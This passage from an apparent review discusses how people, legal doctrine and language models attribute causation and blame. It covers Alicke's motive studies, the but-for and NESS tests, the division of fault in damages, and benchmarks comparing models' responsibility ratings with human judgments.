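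Norm violations can affect which event people call the cause, even when the violation seems irrelevant. In the first study in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read about John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. In one version he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other, cocaine. An oil spill, a hidden stop sign or another driver's failure to stop also contributed to the crash. When asked for the primary cause, 43 of 87 students named John if he was hiding the present, and 69 of 87 if he was hiding the cocaine.

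The effect was smaller on students' ratings of how much John had caused the accident, which were 5.70 out of 10 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. Compensation for the injured driver depended on what else had contributed to the crash, but the study reports no effect of John's motive on it. An irrelevant detail may therefore affect whom people name as the culprit more than how much they think that person should pay.

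In another of Alicke's studies, people saw more causal influence throughout a chain of events if it began with a good act than if it began with a bad one. This effect comes from the moral quality of the first act, so it does not show that people favour earlier or later causes in general.

### Does the wish to blame distort the facts?

Alicke explains such results with a theory of culpable control. Observers consider whether a person acted freely, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. They also react emotionally to the person and the event. A negative reaction can lead them to exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence for blame, or look for facts that support it. Alicke calls this blame validation. In John's case, students who disliked his motive may have wanted to blame him and therefore overestimated his part in the crash.

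Malle and colleagues reply that the motive may be useful evidence. Someone rushing to hide cocaine might drive faster or pay less attention to the road. John drives at about 40 mph in both versions of the story, so speed is a weak explanation, but the study did not measure what students assumed about his attention.

They also cite results that are hard to explain with a general wish to blame. In four of their own studies, people lowered their blame after mitigating information as readily as they raised it after aggravating information. A review of earlier research found only weak correlations between an outcome's severity and people's judgments, averaging 0.08 for responsibility and 0.17 for blame.

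Another reply is that norms can legitimately guide the choice of a main cause. If a crash would not have happened without both the speeding and the oil spill, the causal facts alone do not make either one "the" cause. The choice depends partly on why someone is asking. In an example Alicke takes from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, a woman blames parsnips for her husband's indigestion while his doctor blames his stomach ulcers, and both can be right. Similarly, blaming the crash on the speeding driver points to something a person should have done differently, which is often what people want to know after an accident.

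This reply justifies choosing the speeding over the oil spill as the main cause. It doesn't explain why people chose John so much more often when he was hiding cocaine, since he was speeding in both versions. Unless the motive affected how he drove, the difference looks like bias. Even if it is, other influences of blame on causal judgment might not be mistakes. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal judgment may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how events could have gone differently. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that some cases may not fit standard models such as the Path Model at all.

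Software trained to match human answers could learn the same bias. A variant of the paraphrase test could check for it by comparing the software's answers to two versions of a case that differ only in an irrelevant motive or character trait. Showing both versions to the people who supply the reference answers might also reduce the bias in those answers. In one study that Malle and his co-authors discuss, a person's character affected blame when each participant read about one person, but the effect disappeared when participants compared people of good and bad character.

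## Causation and shares of fault in law

Before awarding damages, a court has to decide whether a party's conduct caused the harm and how much of the loss that party should pay. Lawyers have developed tests for causation and rules for dividing a loss, and researchers have tried to automate both. The researchers' causal programs apply the legal tests exactly, but only after a person has translated the case into formal rules. Language models can generate percentages directly from the case text, but they may not apply any legal test.

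### Cause in fact

Lawyers call an actual cause a cause in fact. A cause in fact is usually necessary for liability but not enough for it. Pisano, Prakken and Sartor (2026), in *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation*, list five typical conditions:

- a wrongful act caused the harm
- the causal link is of a kind that the law recognises
- the party did the act, or is responsible for whoever did it
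- the party acted intentionally or negligently, unless the law imposes strict liability
- nothing excludes liability, as self-defence would

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) contrasts standards like reasonable care with rules. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and a program can check whether a driver's speed exceeds it. Deciding how soon a grocery store should clean up a spill requires a judgment about what is appropriate.

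In the lost backup case, neither reviewer's approval passes the but-for test, but both approvals pass the NESS test. Hart and Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it. Under Wright's definition, which Beckers quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a condition is a cause if some set of existing conditions was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it.

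To test whether Priya's approval was a cause of the loss, an analyst looks for a set of existing conditions that were together enough for the loss but would not have been enough without her approval. The proposal, the unprotected backup and Priya's approval form such a set, so her approval is a cause. Replacing her approval with Tom's gives another such set, so his is a cause too. The analyst can leave Tom's approval out of Priya's set without assuming that he refused, because the test only concerns whether the conditions in the set are enough for the loss.

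Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". This matters in the preemption version of the case, in which Priya's approval triggered the deletion before Tom's arrived. The proposal, the unprotected backup and Tom's approval still look sufficient for the loss, so a simple version of the test counts Tom's approval as a cause even though it came too late to matter. Wright answers that the causal process must be completed in the actual case. Beckers captures this by looking for a chain of direct steps from cause to outcome, each of which passes the test. Tom's approval never triggered a deletion, so no such chain connects it to the loss.

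The NESS test also doesn't rank causes, and all five parties to the lost backup pass it. It is nevertheless popular with people who build attribution tools. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing multi-agent AI systems, uses it as its legal standard.

### Foreseeability

Almost any harm has many causes in fact, so courts need a way to limit liability. Many courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. In US law, foreseeability is part of proximate cause, which *Acting with AI* (2026) describes as the rule that a defendant's negligence must be the foreseeable cause of the injury.

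Pisano and his co-authors illustrate the limit with an 1899 Pennsylvania case, *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*. Berry was breaking a speed limit of eight miles per hour when a tree fell on his car. If he had driven more slowly, he would not have been under the tree when it fell, so his speeding passes the but-for test. The court treated the timing as a coincidence. Speeding is wrongful because drivers can lose control or fail to stop in time, and a falling tree has nothing to do with either risk.

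One exception to the foreseeability requirement is the rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them. If someone punches a person with haemophilia, who then bleeds to death, the attacker can be liable for the death even though the same punch would have given most people only a minor injury.

The answer also depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. According to *Acting with AI*, neither a developer nor a user can predict which error a language model will make, but some scholars argue that such errors are foreseeable as a class. In the lost backup case, the reviewers could easily have foreseen that approving deletions unread might destroy something important, even though they could not have known which file the AI agent would choose. *Acting with AI* accepts that this general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't show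 how to split the fault among several parties.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the lost backup held a client's data and the loss is worth $100,000. A court finds the client 20% at fault for keeping no copy. It assigns 50% to the company that employs the manager and reviewers and runs the AI agent, and 30% to an outside firm that employs the engineer.

The amount the client can recover depends first on how the law treats a claimant's own fault. Under contributory negligence, the older rule in common-law countries, a claimant who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the award by the claimant's share of the fault, which leaves the client $80,000. Many US states use a modified version that bars recovery once the claimant's share reaches a threshold of about half.

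A second set of rules decides who pays. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full $80,000 from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other. The difference matters most when one defendant has no money:

| Rules | Company owes the client | Engineer's firm owes the client | Client receives if the firm is bankrupt |
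|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | Up to $80,000 | Up to $80,000 | $80,000 |

In the last row, the client still cannot collect more than $80,000 in total.

Some places apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of fault reaches a certain threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the company is 50% at fault, it can owe the whole $80,000. If the court shifts one point of fault to the engineer's firm, the company owes only $49,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, calls such jumps liability cliffs. Software that is usually within five points of a court's percentages would therefore be accurate enough for many claims, but near a threshold it could be badly wrong about how much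 a defendant owes.

### A program that checks causes

*A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers questions such as "Did this company's asbestos cause this death?" The user supplies equations describing what depends on what, the facts of the case, and a question in a formal language. The program converts these into a logical formula, and a solver returns yes or no.

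The researchers tested six definitions of causation on five court cases and one example from the philosophical literature. In one of the court cases, Bush shot a man named Geller dead and Dlugash then fired several more shots at the body. Another is the 1928 Alabama lawsuit behind Fischer's example of the driver who didn't brake. The philosophical example is a war crime in which a soldier shoots a prisoner after his sergeant says she will do it if he doesn't. The table covers four of the definitions and shows which of them gave the answer that the researchers considered right:

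| Case | Difficulty | Simple NESS | NESS with interventions | Stepwise NESS | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos from three employers, two of them enough to cause cancer | Overdetermination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smoking and cancer with a shared genetic cause | Confounding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shots at a dead man | Preemption | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parents refuse chemotherapy for their child | Omission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
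| Driver doesn't brake and the brakes are defective | Preemption by an omission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier shoots a prisoner whom the sergeant would have shot | The opposite act leads to the same result | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The version with interventions recalculates the outcome after fixing some variables, and the stepwise version requires every link in a causal chain to pass the test. Halpern's definition fails only on the asbestos case, where it counts pairs of employers, rather than each employer, as the cause. For the same reason, it counts each reviewer's approval as only part of a cause. Stepwise NESS fails only on the war crime. The other two definitions, which are based on whether a set of facts guarantees the outcome, do worse.

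Liepiņa and her co-authors conclude that lawyers should choose the definition that suits the case. This advice is hard to follow in a dispute because a lawyer must first decide whether the case involves, say, preemption, and the opposing lawyer may disagree.

The researchers wrote every model themselves, and their modeling choices settled some of the hardest questions. In the program's model of the brake case, the brakes "fail" only if they malfunction and the driver presses the pedal. He didn't press it, so the brakes never failed, and under the stepwise test only he is to blame. The equation for brake failure therefore contains the asymmetry the legal scholars were arguing about.

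The asbestos model also simplifies *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, the 2002 British case it is based on, by assuming that exposure at any two of three companies was enough to cause the disease. The real case was difficult because medical science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. A program that needs an equation for the disease cannot represent that uncertainty with a single model.

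Speed is less of a problem. On an ordinary laptop, the slowest question about these small models took just under 10 seconds to answer, and most took much less.

### Causation as an argument

Legal claims about causation usually have exceptions and are open to challenge by the other side. *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces equations with rules that normally hold. An argument links facts and rules to a conclusion, and other arguments can attack it. The conclusion stands if its supporters can answer every attack.

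To test whether a fact caused a harm, the analyst adds the fact's opposite as a premise that nothing can override and checks whether this defeats an explanation of the harm. The lost backup has two explanations, one through Priya's approval and one through Tom's. Adding "Priya did not approve" defeats the first, so her approval is a cause under this version of NESS. The 2026 paper adds a but-for test, which a fact passes only if adding its opposite leaves no successful argument for the harm. Priya's approval fails this test because the argument through Tom's approval still succeeds.

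The method handles omissions similarly. In the chemotherapy case, one rule is that leukaemia leads to death, and another is that chemotherapy blocks the first rule. Adding "the parents consented" creates an argument that the child would have had chemotherapy, which defeats the explanation of the death. The parents' refusal is therefore a cause, as is the leukaemia.

A more detailed version includes time and has a general rule that an event cannot bring about a state that already exists. Geller was already dead, so Dlugash's shots did not kill him, but if both men had fired at the same moment, both would have been causes. The same rule would clear Tom if Priya's approval had already triggered the deletion. An analyst would need only the times of the two events and would not have to write a special exception for Tom.

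The 2026 extension adds a second stage. It presumes that every cause in fact is legally relevant, and then looks for exceptions. Three of them come from Wright:

| Exception | Case | What the user must decide |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct | *Kingston* (1927): a railroad's fire merged with another fire, and either was enough to destroy the property | Whether the other fire was wrongful |
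| A later, necessary and highly unexpected event intervened | *Watson* (1910): a railroad spilled gasoline, and three hours later a man's match ignited the vapour | Whether the match was highly unexpected |
| The harm was not part of a foreseeable risk that made the conduct wrongful | *Berry* (1899): a tree fell on a speeding driver | Whether the harm was foreseeable or arose from a foreseeable risk |

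Another exception clears a party whose omission breached no legal duty. The program can therefore hold the Italian parents responsible while clearing the man in a 1959 Pennsylvania case who did not help someone who had fallen into a pit of water.

The program makes the legal reasoning visible, but the user supplies the decisive judgments. In the *Kingston* example, the researchers enter the second fire as not wrongful, and the program clears the railroad. That input assumes what the railroad had to prove. Nobody knew how the second fire had started, and the court said that the railroad would escape liability only if it proved a natural origin.

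The rule for this exception is also too broad. It checks that another cause in fact was not wrongful, but not whether that cause would have been enough to produce the harm without the defendant's conduct. If the user enters the manager's instruction as a cause of the lost backup and marks it as reasonable, the rule would clear the engineer and both reviewers, even though the instruction alone could not have destroyed the backup. The researchers could fix this by testing whether the harm would still have occurred without any of the wrongful acts, which is how they describe the exception in words.

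To use the model checker or the argumentation programs, a person has to extract the facts from the case file and choose the rules. None of these programs divides the loss, so the person also has to determine the percentages of fault in some other way.

### Dividing fault from a case file

*LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could use text to analyse a whole tort case, meaning a dispute over a civil wrong such as injury or property damage. The researchers sampled 1,000 Chinese tort judgments covering 45 types of dispute and gave each model the facts and claims. They compared its answers with the court's decision on seven elements: the plaintiffs, the defendants, the type of dispute, the applicable statutes, the total damages, the apportionment of liability and a summary of the judgment.

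Simple rules extracted the elements that judgments present in a standard format, such as the parties. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted the rest, including the facts, the reasoning on liability and the damages. A trained legal annotator then reviewed everything under a senior researcher's supervision.

GPT-4o scored the answers. Two people independently checked 300 of its ratings, discussed any disagreements with a senior researcher, and concluded that 94.9% were right. Their initial agreement was more modest (kappa 0.619). The 94.9% figure pools all the ratings they checked, so GPT-4o could have been less reliable on apportionment than on simpler items such as the plaintiffs' names. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also among the models tested, which could have favoured them slightly, though neither came first.

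The models were good at identifying defendants and poor at dividing liability among them. These are the scores, out of 100, for six of the eight models:

| Model | Defendants, no guidance | Defendants, structured prompt | Apportionment, no guidance | Apportionment, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 89.2 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 89.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 20.2 | 34.2 |
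| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.6 | 89.2 | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

With the structured prompt, the models followed the steps of a tort case. For each defendant, they had to consider conduct, harm, causation and fault before deciding on a share. They then estimated the total loss and multiplied it by each defendant's share. The structured prompt improved every model's apportionment score.

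The gap between the two tasks comes partly from how the researchers set them up. The case facts already refer to people as "the plaintiff" and "the defendant", so finding the defendants is much easier than finding the responsible parties in an incident report. A high score on apportionment is also harder to get, because the score covers the liable parties, their shares, the form of the remedy and the legal justification. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the percentages were far off.

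The models did little better on total damages. The highest score was 37.8, even though the scoring allowed for reasonable deviations. Errors in valuing damages and dividing fault can compound. If a model values a $100,000 loss at $120,000 and gives a defendant 60% of the fault instead of 50%, it awards $72,000 instead of $50,000.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on reasoning drawn from about 10,600 other judgments. Qwen-3-8B's score for naming the type of dispute rose from 29.5 to 59.0, but its apportionment score rose only from 26.4 to 29.1, a smaller gain than from the structured prompt alone. The model may have learned the courts' categories more than how courts weigh fault. Fine-tuning on general legal syllogisms, which apply a rule to facts to reach a conclusion, lowered the overall score of all three models.

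The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably score higher. More recent results are about road accidents, a narrower area of law.

### Road accidents

Traffic cases suit automation because similar collisions recur and detailed rules cover them. *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrafficRAG, a system that works from video. One model turns the footage into a written description of the scene, the participants and what they did. The system then searches 265 Chinese traffic provisions and 671 earlier cases, and selects statutes and cases that support each other. The language model Qwen3-Max then writes a report that includes each party's share of liability.

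TrafficRAG's shares of fault differed from the reference shares by an average of 5.48 percentage points, compared with 7.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.74 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On a $100,000 loss, an error of 5.48 points is $5,480, which is small enough for the estimates to be useful in settling routine claims. However, TrafficRAG both cited at least one correct statute and reached the reference conclusion on liability in only 77% of cases.

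Li and colleagues also leave unclear who chose the percentages against which the system was tested. They call the reference reports official but say that annotators completed them. If the annotators chose the percentages, the low error shows agreement with the annotators, and not necessarily with the police or a court.

In *AITP*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a model of the same name on accident videos to do a simpler task. The model decides whether one road user bears the main responsibility, two share it equally, or no accident occurred. Three trained annotators labelled each video and settled their disagreements with help from traffic safety specialists. On videos of accidents, AITP was right 72% of the time, while four general models scored between 6% and 34%.

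That gap is weak evidence about legal reasoning, because the general models were small and often failed to detect that an accident had happened. Giving AITP the relevant traffic laws raised its accuracy by only about half a point, perhaps because assigning broad labels rarely requires knowledge of the law. The labels also omit some splits of fault, such as 65–35, because "main responsibility" starts above 70% and "shared equally" covers roughly 50% to 60%.

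In *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tamura and Shin (2026) had models estimate exact percentages of fault from dashcam footage. They had no human labels, so they used labels from an unnamed language model. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on these labels had an average error of 4.9 points, compared with 12.1 for GPT-5, which had no such training.

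This comparison is circular because the Qwen model learned to imitate the labelling model, and the test measured how well it did so. It matched the label exactly in 79% of cases, which Tamura and Shin attribute partly to its learning the specific percentages that appeared in training. When GPT-5 disagreed with a label, it may have been right. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that the labels are not legal ground truth and should not be used to decide real claims. Until people check the labels, the results show that a small model can copy a larger one's judgments of fault, but not that either model judges fault well.

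Another of their results matters for software that works only from text. Without images, GPT-5's error rose to 24.9 points, and it named the main responsible party correctly in 63% of cases, not much better than the 52% it would get by always blaming the driver with the camera. Tamura and Shin conclude that the video contains information that a description can't replace. But the text-only version seems to have given the model only a description of the scene, while the other versions also included notes on the accident's cause and how to prevent it. A fuller written account might have closed some of the gap.

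### Predicting a percentage and reasoning about fault

A system can predict the percentages of fault a court assigns without identifying the court's reasons for them. If courts hold the following driver fully liable in most rear-end collisions, a program can do well just by recognising a rear-end collision, but it would be wrong when the driver in front had reversed. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) criticises existing judgment-prediction benchmarks for scoring only the final order and ignoring whether a model covered the right issues and reasoned about them correctly.

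TrafficRAG's results give this objection some support. With neither statutes nor earlier cases, its average error was 31.8 points. Statutes alone reduced the error to 23.6, and similar cases alone reduced it to 15.7. Similar cases therefore improved the system's estimates of each share of fault more than statutes did.

Using similar cases may be a legitimate way to estimate a share of fault, though. Statutes rarely specify how many percentage points a particular mistake is worth, and lawyers also look at earlier awards. People also expect a fair court to treat similar cases alike. Statutes and cases together produced a lower error, 10.4 points, than either did alone, and the error fell to 5.5 when the system selected statutes and cases that were consistent with each other. *LexChain* improved apportionment with a structured prompt that made models consider conduct, causation and fault, which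 suggests that these reasoning steps can help.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) examines 102,721 civil cases in US federal and state courts and finds that tort cases were the most predictable kind. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones. A good average score on tort cases could therefore come mainly from cases whose outcome was never in much doubt, rather than from the uncertain cases where people most need an explanation.

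The objection matters more for some uses than for others. An insurer deciding whether to settle needs only an accurate forecast of what a court is likely to award. A party that has to pay is entitled to know which of its acts or omissions justified its share. One way to test whether a model bases the shares on relevant facts is to change a single fact and see whether the percentages change. In the lost backup case, the reviewers' share should fall if the proposal had described the files as temporary copies, and should stay the same if only the reviewers' names change. A model that passes many such tests is at least using the facts that matter, whether or not its written reasons are the ones that produced the percentages.

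Predicting a percentage also requires past decisions to learn from. Courts have divided fault in many car crashes, but in far fewer cases where an AI agent proposed the harmful act and people approved it. For the lost backup, a system that relied on similar cases would have to base its percentages on disputes about human employees or ordinary software, and someone would still have to argue that those disputes were comparable.

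## How closely language models match human judgments

Researchers can compare how people and language models assign blame in any story, including kinds of cases on which courts have rarely ruled. In these comparisons, models tend to match people's ranking of the parties by blame better than the level of blame people assign. Models sometimes reach human-like answers by relying on different features of the story than people do.

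### Stories from psychology experiments

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers. In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to ride, climbs on, and the horse breaks. The researchers asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each story, in this case whether Billy caused the horse to break. They labelled the story "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

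Larger and newer models generally matched these labels more often. GPT-2 matched 34.4% of the causal labels and 26.6% of the moral ones, while GPT-4 matched 43.1% and 41.9%. Even GPT-4's figures are low, since always answering "no" would have matched about 35% of the causal labels, and always answering "ambiguous" about 47% of the moral ones. The two models' scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated the older models' answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" but asked chat models for a label. Among models measured the same way, a later version of GPT-3.5 matched more of the causal labels than its predecessor (41.3% against 37.8%) but fewer of the moral ones (20.2% against 32.3%).

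The stories vary in features that affect people's judgments, such as whether an event was abnormal. To measure a feature's influence, Nie and colleagues subtracted the average rate of "yes" answers in stories without the feature from the rate in stories with it. Among people, an abnormal event raised the rate by about 25 percentage points. It had a larger effect on one version of GPT-3.5 and little effect on several small models. People also tended to pick out events that broke a rule, while two GPT-3.5 models tended to pick out events that were merely unusual. A model with that tendency might overlook rule-breaking that has become routine.

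Misunderstanding the stories does not fully explain why the stronger models' answers differed from people's. For each of four models, researchers read the explanations for 20 answers that differed from people's. A small GPT-3 model's explanations misstated the facts in 11 of the 20 cases, and GPT-4's in none.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology studies with GPT-4 and three other models. The models' agreement with people varied by study. The models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less between runs than people's answers vary between individuals.

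### Rating responsibility and blame

Yu and colleagues tested newer models with SAB-Bench, their set of 7,639 questions. Of these, 4,776 use stories built from 11 templates, which cover events such as traffic accidents, food allergies and drownings. The templates let the researchers vary the five factors from attribution theory, such as intention and obligation. The other 2,863 questions use posts from r/AmItheAsshole that a language model rewrote as short, neutral stories. The stories are in both Chinese and English, so only about half the questions are distinct. The artillery story can supply six questions in each language, two for each person.

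The researchers gave 32 models four kinds of prompt. These asked for an answer alone, step-by-step reasoning before the answer, a review of the model's first answer, or an analysis of the five factors before the answer. Grok-4.3 had the highest average accuracy (58.0%) and rank correlation (0.627) across the prompts and both types of question, responsibility and blame. Across all 32 models, average accuracy was higher for responsibility than for blame (43.1% against 39.8%), but rank correlation was higher for blame (0.400 against 0.348).

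A program that always answered "high" to the responsibility questions would do about as well as the average model, because "high" is the correct label for 42.7% of them. The researchers also fine-tuned mBERT, a small text classifier, on labelled stories, and it scored 43.5% on responsibility and 31.6% on blame. A fixed rule inspired by Mao and Gratch's program scored 46.9% on blame, compared with 60.0% for Grok-4.3, even though the rule used the reference values of the five factors and Grok-4.3 used only the text. Either the rule combines the factors poorly or the experts also considered other things.

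Larger models did better. Among the 23 open-source models, with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. Newer models of similar size also did better. Accuracy on responsibility rose from 37.8% for Qwen2-7B to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.4% for Qwen3-8B. The test did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, which may match people more closely. For several companies, it used smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

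The prompt made little difference to average accuracy, which was 40.5% for direct answers, 43.1% with step-by-step reasoning, 40.3% with self-review and 41.9% with the five factors. Giving a model the right factors to consider therefore helped less than letting it reason step by step in its own way.

Results varied much more with the relationship between the parties. This table gives accuracy in percent, with the score for always choosing the most common label as a baseline:

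| Type of story | Responsibility: GPT-5-mini | Responsibility: Grok-4.3 | Responsibility: baseline | Blame: GPT-5-mini | Blame: Grok-4.3 | Blame: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority between the parties | 55.9 | 51.8 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 61.5 | 26.0 |
| One party supervises the other | 51.9 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 46.1 | 29.0 |
| Chain of command | 46.2 | 48.0 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 32.2 |
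| Rewritten Reddit posts | 61.9 | 66.6 | 51.2 | 49.4 | 60.3 | 44.1 |

When one party supervised another, as a parent supervises a child, none of the 32 models beat the baseline on responsibility. The models also ranked responsibility less accurately in stories with authority. For the nine models in the closed-source group, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 when nobody had authority over anyone else, from 0.18 to 0.33 with a supervisor, and from 0.21 to 0.32 in a chain of command. The supervisor stories have only two parties, so a single tie can remove all the ranking information, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop matters for organisations, where most incidents involve managers and subordinates.

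Some models also found unintentional acts harder to judge. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on responsibility was 62.8% when the party had acted deliberately and 42.0% when it had not. On blame, the figures were 54.3% and 33.1%. Grok-4.3, by contrast, was slightly more accurate on blame when the act was unintentional.

### Comparing models with two experts

The two experts who labelled SAB-Bench agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues removed the 1,161 disputed questions, and Grok-4.3 matched the experts' labels on only 58.0% of the rest.

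The comparison somewhat favours the experts, though. They received definitions of the four levels ("medium" responsibility, for example, meant a substantial contribution limited by mitigating factors), practised on a pilot set and could ask about unclear boundaries. The models were given only the labels "high", "medium", "low" and "no", so some of their errors may come from interpreting the scale differently. This would affect accuracy more than rank correlation.

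The filtering also removed 17% of the questions based on Reddit posts but only 11% of those based on templates, so the final set contains a smaller share of realistic and ambiguous cases. Two experts who agree with each other may still disagree with most people, or with experts elsewhere.

### Finding the five factors inside a model

Matching people's labels doesn't show that a model considered the same things. To investigate this, Yu and colleagues examined the hidden states of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. For each factor, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state z the probability that the factor is present:

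p = σ(w · z + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For the template stories, the researchers tested each probe on a type of event absent from its training data. Probes for intention and obligation approached 90% accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Qwen models, while probes for foreknowledge were less accurate. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. At most layers of the three larger models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only letter patterns in the story, which suggests that they detected more than surface wording.

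The models had much of this information before they wrote any reasoning. At the last word of the prompt, the probes averaged 73.8%, compared with 71.1% just before the models gave their ratings.

A model can encode information without using it, so the researchers also changed the hidden states. They took the direction associated with a factor, removed its overlap with the other factors' directions, and shifted the hidden state along it just before the model gave its rating. If the model uses obligation as people do, adding the obligation direction should raise the rating and subtracting it should lower it. A test passed only if the rating moved as predicted in significantly more than half of the questions. The shift also had to outperform equally large shifts in a random direction and in a direction learned from shuffled labels.

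Five models, five factors and two types of judgment gave 50 tests at each depth in the network. At 60% depth, 33 tests passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. The tests for intention and obligation passed for every model and both types of judgment at 60% and 80% depth. The tests for controllability passed least often.

These results show that the factors can influence a rating, but not that the model combines them sensibly. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, but its accuracy on responsibility was only about 14%, worse than random guessing. The experiments don't show how larger models make these judgments.

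### Force and effort in a failed lift

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, studied a game with exact numbers. Two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength S, from 1 to 10, is the most force they can exert, and their effort E is the fraction of that strength they use. Their force is

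F = S × E.

The lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box. People and models rate each contestant's blame from 0 to 10 if the lift fails, and their credit if it succeeds.

The researchers compared these ratings with seven formulas. Three use only a contestant's actual force, strength or effort. Three others use P, the probability that a contestant could have changed the outcome by trying harder while the partner's effort stayed the same. After a failure, P is the share of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point up to 100%, at which the lift would have succeeded.

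Suppose the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. A uses 20% effort and B uses 60%, so their forces are 1 and 3, and the lift fails. A would have needed at least 40% effort, because 5 × 0.4 + 3 = 5. Of the 80 levels above 20%, 61 are high enough, so A's P is 61/80 = 0.763. B would have needed at least 80%, which 21 of the 40 levels above 60% satisfy, so B's P is 0.525. The formulas then give these amounts of blame:

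| Basis for blame | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − F | 9 | 7 |
| Strength | S | 5 | 5 |
| Effort | 1 − E | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| What the contestant could have changed | P | 0.763 | 0.525 |
| What the partner could have changed | 1 − partner's P | 0.475 | 0.238 |
| What both could have changed | Average of the previous two | 0.619 | 0.381 |
| Combined | Average of "effort" and "both" | 0.709 | 0.391 |

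The formulas use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a row. After a success, credit rises with force or effort, and P becomes the probability that less effort would have made the lift fail.

In this example, force and effort both make A more blameworthy. To separate the two factors, the researchers also used pairs of contestants with equal force or equal effort. Suppose A has a strength of 10 and uses 20% effort, while B has a strength of 4 and uses 50%, so each exerts a force of 2. They are equally blameworthy under the force formula, but A is more blameworthy under the effort formula.

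When two contestants had exerted equal force, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 blamed them about equally, while people put more blame on the stronger one, who had tried less. When both had tried equally hard, the models blamed the weaker contestant more, while people blamed both about equally. Across all failures, people's ratings correlated with the combined formula at 0.92. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.46 after failures, but at 0.90 after successes.

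Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, extended the study of blame and credit to ten models. The table gives correlations for five of them:

| Model | Failure: force | Failure: combined | Success: force | Success: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
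| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two formulas fit the models' judgments about equally well after successes, so the evidence that models rely on force comes mainly from failures. Even after failures, force had no advantage for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models in each family generally matched people better on failures, but force was still the better explanation for most of these larger models.

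This difference matters for attribution tools because incident reports are about failures. Suppose an experienced reviewer and a trainee each catch two of the five errors in a proposal. A tool that relied on force would assign them equal blame, although the experienced reviewer could more easily have caught the other three.

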